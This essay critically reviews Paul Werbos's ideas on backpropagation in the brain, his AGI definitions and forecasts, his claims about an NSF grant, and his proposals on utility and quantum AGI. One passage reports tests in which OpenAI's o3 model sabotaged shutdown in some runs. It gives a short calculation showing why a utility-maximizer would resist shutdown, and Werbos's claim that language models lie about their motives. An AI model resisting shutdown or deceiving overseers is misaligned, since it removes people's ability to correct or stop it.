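The 2016 study by Werbos and Davis began with a remark by the neuroscientist Barry Richmond. In his recordings, Richmond saw a quiet period of 10 to 20 milliseconds (ms), then 40 to 50 ms in which signals flowed in the usual direction, and then 40 to 50 ms in which they seemed to flow backward. He guessed that the last part was related to adaptation.

Werbos and Davis looked for the same pattern in existing data. Recordings from the surface of the cortex were unsuitable, and raw recordings from deep inside rats' brains showed no clear quiet periods. Their third source was a public database from György Buzsáki's laboratory, where Shigeyoshi Fujisawa and colleagues had recorded from rats' prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. These data were already "spike-sorted", meaning the laboratory had worked out which neuron produced each electrical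 pulse, or spike.

They used one session from one rat. Because the theory holds that pyramidal cells signal in bursts, they threw out every spike that had no other spike from the same neuron within 6 ms. Doing so removed about a third of the data and made the patterns stronger. This filter was the easier half of an established method for sorting bursts, and they didn't have the time or resources to do the rest.

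Werbos and Davis looked for a clock by cutting the recording into cycles of a trial length and laying the cycles on top of each other. Stacking the records of a hundred days would reveal the quietest hour for electricity use in the same way, but with 25-hour "days", the quiet hours would fall in different places and the stack would look flat. They tried every length from 100 to 200 ms in steps of 0.1 ms. The quietest periods appeared with cycles of about 154 ms, with weaker candidates near 145 and 134 ms. With cycles of 153.4 ms in stacks of 1,000, the quietest 10 ms periods contained 127 pyramidal-cell spikes in total, compared with 313 for average periods of the same length.

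Much of that difference may come from the method. For each stack, the program chose whichever 10 ms period was quietest, and the quietest period is below average even in random data. If fifteen periods contain an average of four random spikes each, the quietest will usually contain about one.

The result also depended surprisingly little on the exact length of the cycle. Over 1,000 cycles, an error of 0.1 ms adds up to 100 ms, or about two-thirds of a cycle, which should blur any real quiet period. Yet every length Werbos and Davis tested from 153 to 155 ms gave between 127 and 159 spikes in its quiet periods, and 154.5 ms tied with 153.4. They were disappointed not to get a sharp answer at this stage. They chose 153.4 ms after using further measures, but the margins were small. In the final comparison, its quiet periods contained 134 spikes, while those of three other lengths contained 135.

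### Did the signals run backward?

To test for a backward pass, Werbos and Davis split each cycle in half. They reasoned that if the brain only calculates forward, the second half should tend to repeat the order in which neurons fired in the first. If the brain alternates between forward and backward passes, the second half should look more like a mirror image of the first. Suppose five neurons fire in the order 1-2-3-4-5 and then 5-4-3-2-1. Turning the second half into a mirror image of the first takes no swaps of adjacent numbers, while turning it into a repetition takes ten.

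At 153.4 ms, the error score was 292 for the mirror image and 439 for repetition. Any two neurons fire either in the same order as before or in the opposite order, so these scores mean that about 60 percent of pairs reversed their order, compared with 50 percent by chance. The figure was about 56 percent when cycles with more activity counted for more. A separate test compared the timing of each neuron's own spikes in the two halves, and the error was again lower for the mirror image, by about a quarter.

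The mirror image did better at every cycle length Werbos and Davis tried, including those near 134 and 145 ms. They present this as a strength, but it is also a reason for caution. If the brain alternates on a fixed clock, cutting the recording at the wrong length should mix the two passes and weaken the effect.

A simpler explanation needs no backward pass. Neurons tend to fire in clusters, and the analysis used only those that fired in both halves of a cycle. Suppose neuron A fires a tight cluster spanning the midpoint, with spikes 5 ms before and 5 ms after it, while neuron B fires 40 ms before and 30 ms after. The order is B-A in the first half and A-B in the second, which counts as a reversal. Running the same analysis on simulated neurons that fire in clusters but have no backward pass would show how much of the 60 percent is due to clustering. Werbos and Davis reported no formal significance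 tests and said their measures still needed simulation studies or further mathematical work.

Werbos and Davis said they aimed only to show that the available data do not rule out models based on backpropagation. On his website, Werbos goes further and describes the study as "strongly favoring my theory". The data support the more modest claim. Werbos and Davis suggested repeating the analysis on the other sessions in the database, which would show whether the 153.4 ms cycle is stable.

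A backward wave in the brain could be real without being a backward pass of derivatives. *Mathematical derivation of wave propagation properties in hierarchical neural networks* (2023) analyzes networks in which higher layers predict the activity of lower ones and errors correct the predictions. With realistic delays of 10 to 20 ms between layers, these networks produce rhythmic waves that can travel in either direction. Longer delays and stronger correction from below favor backward waves.

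### Learning from errors without a separate backward pass

Many researchers now take seriously the idea that the cortex does something like backpropagation. O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, argues that it must, because no other learning method has produced comparable abilities in machines. He cites Werbos's thesis as one of the origins of backpropagation. But O'Reilly thinks the brain gets the derivatives differently, from changes in ordinary activity over time.

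In his account, the cortex first sends the thalamus a prediction of what will happen next. About 100 ms later, a burst from lower areas of the cortex delivers what actually happened. The thalamus passes both patterns back to the cortex, one after the other. Because neurons in the cortex have connections running both ways, the change spreads to the neurons that helped to make the prediction. If one of them was active at 0.5 during the prediction and rises to 0.7 with the outcome, the difference of 0.2 approximates the error signal that backpropagation would have given it. The rule for changing a synapse is:

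Δw = x⁺y⁺ − x⁻y⁻

- Δw is the change in the strength of the synapse.
- x is the activity of the sending neuron, and y is the activity of the receiving neuron.
- The minus sign marks activity during the prediction, and the plus sign marks activity during the outcome.

If both neurons go from 1 to 2, the change is 4 − 1 = 3. If they go from 2 to 1, it is −3, and if they stay at 2, it is zero. Hebb's rule, by contrast, would strengthen the synapse most when both neurons stay at 2.

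Jang and colleagues, a team that includes O'Reilly, tested this in slices of mouse brain. They stimulated the incoming fibers at 25 or 50 pulses a second, with a matching low or high current in the receiving cell, and could change the level halfway through a 200 ms window. After ten repetitions, they measured how strongly the cell responded:

| Activity in the two halves | Response 30–35 minutes later (1 = unchanged) | Cells tested |
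|---|---|---|
| Low, then high | 1.42 | 12 |
| High, then low | 0.73 | 18 |
| Low throughout | 1.12 | 12 |
| High throughout | 1.09 | 11 |

Neither steady condition produced a reliable change, so the results fit O'Reilly's rule and count against a simple version of Hebb's. However, the slices came from the hippocampus, not the neocortex, and the experimenters supplied the changes in activity themselves. The experiment shows that synapses can respond to such changes, but not that a living cortex produces the right ones across many layers.

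O'Reilly's theory keeps much of Werbos's. The cortex and thalamus still learn by predicting and work in a regular cycle of about 200 ms, with bursts, but no separate pass carries derivatives backward. Other researchers would drop the cycle too. In *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, dedicated neurons carry the errors and learning never switches off, so the network needs no separate phases. O'Reilly objects that the cortex is too interconnected to keep such error signals separate from other signals. If either theory is correct, the brain needs something like derivatives, as Werbos said, but gets them in a different way.

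### How much of a mouse is inborn?

Even if the cortex learns in this way, learning may explain only a small part of what a mouse does. Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* that most animal behavior comes from the genome. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by a mother of another species still dig like their biological parents. Natural selection would favor such inborn behavior. If two species end up equally capable as adults, the one born with 98 percent of its adult ability will outcompete one born with 50 percent that needs a month to learn the rest.

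Werbos's 1997 reply about hoofed animals, that evolution can supply a good starting point for learning, applies here too. He accepted that many reflexes and low-level circuits are inborn. But he pointed to experiments in which neurons in another part of the cortex learned to detect edges, a job usually associated with the visual areas, so the cortex can learn even a skill that may be inborn. The deer mice do not refute his account of intelligence, because he never counted inborn skill as intelligence.

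They do limit how much of a mouse's behavior that account can explain. Zador agrees with Werbos that the mouse is a sensible target for AI, and that inborn and learned abilities work together. Rats, for example, are born ready to form maps of space but have to learn each place. The two differ over what engineers most need to copy. Werbos wants a general learning system that can start with almost no specific knowledge, while Zador stresses the inborn wiring that lets an animal learn quickly.

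The genome is too small to list every connection in that wiring. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) use artificial networks to study how a comparatively simple genome could still specify a circuit that works at birth. Werbos had allowed for this limit when he wrote that evolution would pass on specific information only as far as DNA permits. But he did not say in that reply how good the starting point has to be. An artificial mouse with the right learning rule and random initial weights might need far more experience than a real mouse gets in its lifetime.

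## Where does he think AGI comes from, and how have his expectations held up?

In a 2023 blog post, *Artificial General Intelligence AGI*, Werbos defines an AGI as a universal learning system, one that can learn to decide well or to predict well in any environment. Most writers use the term for AI that matches people across most tasks, but his definition doesn't require any particular level of ability. An artificial mouse would qualify, and so would something much less intelligent, as long as it learned broadly enough.

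He writes that modern AGI, in practice, combines three kinds of learning: learning to decide, learning to predict or describe the world, and learning to minimize some function F(W), where W stands for all of a network's weights and F measures its error. He now calls the first kind RLADP, for reinforcement learning and approximate dynamic programming. The first two kinds rely on the third. For example, if a Model network predicts w × 3 and the outcome is 12, its squared error is (3w − 12)². That is 81 when w = 1 and zero when w = 4, so training moves w toward 4. A Critic learns similarly, by reducing the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation.

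Werbos contrasts this with what he calls the "Old AI" of expert systems, which followed rules that people had programmed. He also rejects the Turing test, in which a machine passes if a judge can't tell its conversation from a person's. Eliza, an early chat program, convinced him that the test was unreliable. When he and his NSF colleagues were planning a program on intelligence, some of them asked whether he wanted to set such a high standard. He asked in return whether they should call a system intelligent if it could not learn.

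### The 2008 program and the deep learning boom

That program was Cognitive Optimization and Prediction (COPN). The call for proposals, the NSF's *Emerging Frontiers in Research and Innovation 2008* (2007), gives Werbos's email address as the contact for the topic. The NSF wanted engineers and neuroscientists to work out how vertebrate brains learn to predict and decide, and to use the answer to create general-purpose designs. It left out empathy and symbolic reasoning because it considered them additions to "the part which we inherit from the mouse". Every project had to take on a difficult engineering problem, and the NSF would accept even the game of Go.

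Werbos is right that COPN funded Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun. NSF's *FY 2008 Awards Announcement* (2008) lists four COPN grants. One, "Deep learning in the mammalian visual cortex", went to Ng, of Stanford, working with LeCun, Ed Boyden and Yang Dan. The other three went to projects on recording from networks of living neurons, how the brain controls the hand, and running the electric power grid.

He goes much further in *Seeing the Sky* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk, where he claims that this grant started the deep learning revolution. In *Response Submitted to NSF/TIP request for guidance on new roadmap* (2023), he writes that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin "knew" deep learning would not work until he saw the results of the grant, which Werbos says he "personally pushed through the system".

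The dates are evidence against the larger claim. NYU's project page *Deep Learning* dates LeCun's work on the subject from September 2004. Full COPN proposals were due on April 30, 2008, and LeCun was presenting strong results less than three weeks later. His slides, *Deep Learning* (LeCun 2008), report that convolutional networks misread 0.62 percent of a standard set of handwritten digits, compared with 1.40 percent for a rival method, support vector machines. On a large set of object images, the error rates were 7.8 and 43.3 percent, respectively.

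The grant was also mainly for studying how brains learn, rather than building better image classifiers. According to the abstract reproduced in Grantome's *EFRI 0835878*, the team planned experiments on the visual cortex to test whether brains learn from purely local feedback, a question close to the old dispute over backpropagation in the brain. Brain-like image processing was an "additional goal".

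Brin admitted he had been a skeptic. World Economic Forum's *Google co-founder Sergey Brin* (2017) quotes him as saying that, when he trained in the 1990s, "everybody knew that AI didn't work". He recalled dismissing work from inside Google. According to World Economic Forum's *An Insight, An Idea with Sergey Brin* (2017), Jeff Dean of the Google Brain project told him in 2011 that the computer had made a picture of a cat.

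The grant may still have had some influence at Google, because Ng started Google Brain with Dean and Greg Corrado that year (Giacaglia, 2022, *Google Brain*) and could have brought ideas from the NSF project. If so, the grant was one contribution to a field that was already growing. The biography *Paul Werbos* on tosavetheworld.ca repeats the larger claim, but it is not independent support because it refers readers to Werbos's own website for the evidence.

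### A century to the mouse, but AGI already here

The success of deep learning did not make Werbos optimistic about matching a mouse. In *when and how could humans build things as smart as a mouse?* (May 2013), a reply to people who expected AI to carry on after humanity had destroyed itself, he estimated that it would take about a century, and only if people worked harder and had more funding than he could see at the time. In his 2014 paper, he wrote that "we will be lucky" to reach the creative stage, the last of his four, within a century. He expected that fully mastering vector intelligence, the first stage, would take another 20 to 25 years or more.

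The forecast for vector intelligence can't have failed yet, because the period it covers ends between 2034 and 2039 at the earliest. It is also partly about mathematics. Werbos wanted theorems about universal learning for continuous variables, like those that already existed for Solomonoff's method, so better products alone would not fulfill the forecast.

Werbos's forecast of a century is hard to judge because it refers to "full, optimal learning machines". An artificial mouse only has to learn as well as a real one, and Werbos does not think mice learn optimally, so engineers could build the mouse long before the machine in his forecast.

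One part of the creative stage arrived early. Werbos's own example of a problem that small adjustments can't solve was Go. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) note in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* that by 2022 AI could easily beat any human player. They also warn that systems trained on games can fail badly when the rules change slightly, so winning at Go doesn't amount to general creativity. Still, someone who expected the whole stage to take a century would probably not have expected this part so soon.

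By 2021 Werbos was writing as if AGI had arrived. *Terrible news on out of control AI* (2021) includes his reply to a request for advice on threats that a proposed United Nations office might study. He wrote that AI going out of control was "not a risk" but "a certainty", because political and economic competition would force people to deploy ever higher levels of AGI. The following year he debated Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, who mentioned object-recognition problems that current neural networks could not handle. According to *Brief summary of deep debate on how serious are the threats* (2022), Werbos replied that the second of his four stages already dealt with these problems, and that China was following his roadmap.

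His definition of AGI explains most of the apparent contradiction. He ranks AGI in levels that begin with the lamprey, a jawless fish, and rise through the rat to humans. A universal learner at the lamprey's level could be managing a market or a power grid today while mouse-level AI is still decades away. In the same 2021 message, he describes developers as still "on the path up to mammal-level AI".

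But he also says there that people are "quietly deploying already" new quantum and multimodular systems, which he places above the human level. In 2012 he had written that there were no functioning designs for any level above the mouse. The two statements conflict under any definition of AGI. The message mentions impressive demonstrations by two companies, RTX and PwC, but it doesn't identify a quantum or multimodular system that anyone was using.

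The definition also has a drawback. No learner does well in every possible world, so "universal" can only mean learning fairly well in a reasonable range of environments. AGI by that standard may indeed be in use already, but a policymaker can infer very little about the danger from that fact alone.

In 2026 Werbos used the term AGI even more loosely. *Dialogue with world's smartest LLM on what will decide on human extinction* (2026) reproduces an exchange between him and DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, with a person relaying the messages. He calls DeepSeek one of the world's "most truly intelligent" AGIs, although in 2023 he had described early work on generative AI as narrow. His evidence was the conversation itself and what he had heard about DeepSeek's reputation. Judging it this way is close to the Turing test, which he had rejected. Neither this post nor another from the same month,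 *Cybersocial Contract* (2026), gives a new date for matching a mouse.

### Who sets U?

If AGI is a machine that learns to maximize U, that raises the question of who chooses U. Werbos traces this question back through the utilitarians to Aristotle. In 2021 he wrote that anyone who installs a true AGI has to build in some way of judging results, and that trying to avoid this only hides the choice and raises the risks.

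Suppose an AGI runs a power grid during a shortage and can supply either a factory that pays 5 or a hospital that pays 3. If U counts only revenue, the system learns to cut off the hospital, and a better learner will do so more reliably. If U also subtracts 100 whenever the hospital loses power, choosing the factory is worth −95, and the system learns to keep the hospital running, using the same learning method.

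For this reason, Werbos does not think keeping machines simple would keep them safe. He recalls that the NSF and NASA once studied plans to develop the moon with hordes of robots that he calls "artificial metal cockroaches". The robots would have been intelligent enough to survive and dominate, but not refined enough to benefit people. He accepts some of the blame for the direction AI has taken. He says developers are building systems that maximize one central U and treat people as things to manage, because the mathematics and tools for doing so exist.

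In June 2025, he applied the same reasoning to language models in an email discussion of an article by the law professor Nita Farahany about tests of OpenAI's o3 model. The model had sabotaged attempts to shut it down in 7 of 100 runs, and in 79 of 100 when researchers left out an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. Werbos (2025), in *When AI Refuses to Die*, answered that powerful language models typically lie and rarely reveal the utility function (U) that motivates them. He thinks engineers could design a system motivated to find the truth and be honest about it, but that few organizations want to pay for the delay.

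Under his equations, a system that maximizes U might resist being switched off. If it expects 1 unit of utility at every step forever, and r = 0.25, then J = (1 + J)/1.25, which gives J = 4. If shutdown means J = 0, the system gets a higher J by preventing shutdown, unless U gives enough weight to obedience.

This explanation assumes that a language model pursues the U its developers used in training, which is doubtful. Developers first train these models to predict text, scoring them only on accuracy. Later they adjust the models' weights by rewarding some answers over others. But a finished model no longer receives the reward, and it may have learned habits that merely happened to earn a high score. Its developers could therefore know exactly what U they used and still not know what the model will try to do, a problem that Werbos's focus on who sets U leaves out.

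He does consider what happens when many systems pursue different goals. *Cybersocial Contract* treats AGI systems as new players in a game that people are already playing, and warns that the game is heading for a bad Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own choice. Suppose two companies can each be careful or rush. If both are careful, each gets 3, and if both rush, each gets 1. If only one rushes, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each company does better by rushing, so both rush and each gets 1 instead of 3.

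Werbos proposes a "cybersocial contract", an international agreement that would bring people and AGI systems closer to an outcome like 3 and 3. He does not want to slow AI down to get there. In 2021 he compared its development to riding a bicycle, which becomes less stable at low speed. His posts describe the contract's aim but not a procedure for combining the utility functions of billions of people who disagree, so the contract does not settle who sets U.

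### Quantum AGI

By December 2025, in *Imminent threat of human global suicide within a decade*, Werbos feared that three current wars could escalate with new technologies and cause human extinction. He considers survival a "minefield" problem (nonconvex, in mathematical terms), in which most paths lead to sudden disaster and the few safe ones are easy to miss. In such problems, as in Go, a system that improves only by small steps can get stuck far from the best answer.

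His proposed solution is quantum AGI, which would use quantum hardware to improve all three kinds of learning. The hardware would put a physical system into many states at once and let it settle into the best one. He compares this to hiring a million of Schrödinger's cats to search a million gopher holes at the same time. He has a patent on the method, and he says experiments by IBM and others already show an advantage in special cases.

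Nobody has demonstrated a quantum AGI, and a patent does not show that one would work. This kind of search also has a known limit. If a problem has no structure to exploit, a standard quantum computer needs about 800 steps to find the one right option among a million, which is a large speedup but far from a millionfold one. Werbos says his hardware works differently from standard quantum computers, so he would have to show that it avoids this limit.

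### Einstein before the mouse

Werbos's expectation about the order of progress is easier to check than his dates, and it has held up badly. In 1997 he doubted that an artificial Einstein could come before even a crude artificial mouse. By late 2026, AI systems had proved major theorems and could finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, though nobody had built the mouse first. These systems may not be Einsteins, but they do the kind of abstract reasoning that Werbos expected to come later.

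A defender of Werbos could point out that these systems learn by backpropagation and that developers also train them with reinforcement learning. That is a success for his view that AI would come from learning rather than programmed rules. It doesn't support the order he expected, because the same methods produced advanced reasoning before they produced mouse-level intelligence.

A better defense is that language models learned from text by people, whose brains had already done what a mouse's brain does and much more. On Werbos's ladder, learning from the experience of others belongs above the mouse, and written language let engineers begin there. This may explain why the forecast failed, but anyone who makes this defense also concedes that engineers did not have to rebuild the lower levels themselves.

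The remaining defense is that learning to live in the physical world is a separate achievement. Zador, LeCun and 25 other researchers made a similar case in a 2022 paper, where they proposed an "embodied Turing test" that an artificial animal passes if nobody can tell its behavior from the real animal's. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. The animal could be a robot or a simulation, and the tests would progress from worms and flies through fish and rodents to primates.

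This resembles Werbos's ladder, and the reasoning behind it is similar too. Zador and colleagues argue that matching animals' perception and movement is most of the work of building general AI, and that the step from there to human-level intelligence would be much smaller. Progress since 2022 has weakened that argument too, at least for abstract reasoning.

The two tests measure different things, however. Werbos's test measures how well a system learns in unfamiliar environments, whether or not it has a body or behaves like a mouse. A universal learner that ran power grids could pass it without being able to dig a burrow. The embodied test requires the behavior of a particular species, much of which may be inborn. A robot mouse with excellent built-in reflexes could do well on many of the tasks without learning anything, and Werbos would not call it intelligent. Zador and colleagues do suggest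 adding tests of continual learning and generalization, which would make the two tests more similar.

They wrote in 2022 that no AI system was close to passing. That judgment is more than four years old and may no longer hold for robots in late 2026. They also contrasted AI's energy use with that of animals. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours, enough to run a 20-watt human brain for about 5,700 years. Neither Werbos's definition of the mouse level nor the basic embodied test limits energy use, so a machine could meet both and still be far less efficient than a mouse.

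Some neuroscientists still expect the study of the brain to lead to AGI. In *Toward a foundational brain model of intelligence*, Wang (2026) argues that AI still lacks some mental abilities and proposes building a working model of the brain around the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and self-control. Wang describes a network that learned to sort cards by shape or color and to work out from its mistakes when the rule had changed. Bitterman's rats improved on a related task, but his fish did not. When the researchers switched off one type of simulated neuron, the network's performance fell to chance. Such models are still small, and Wang describes a first attempt to combine one with a realistic map of the cortex as a "baby step".
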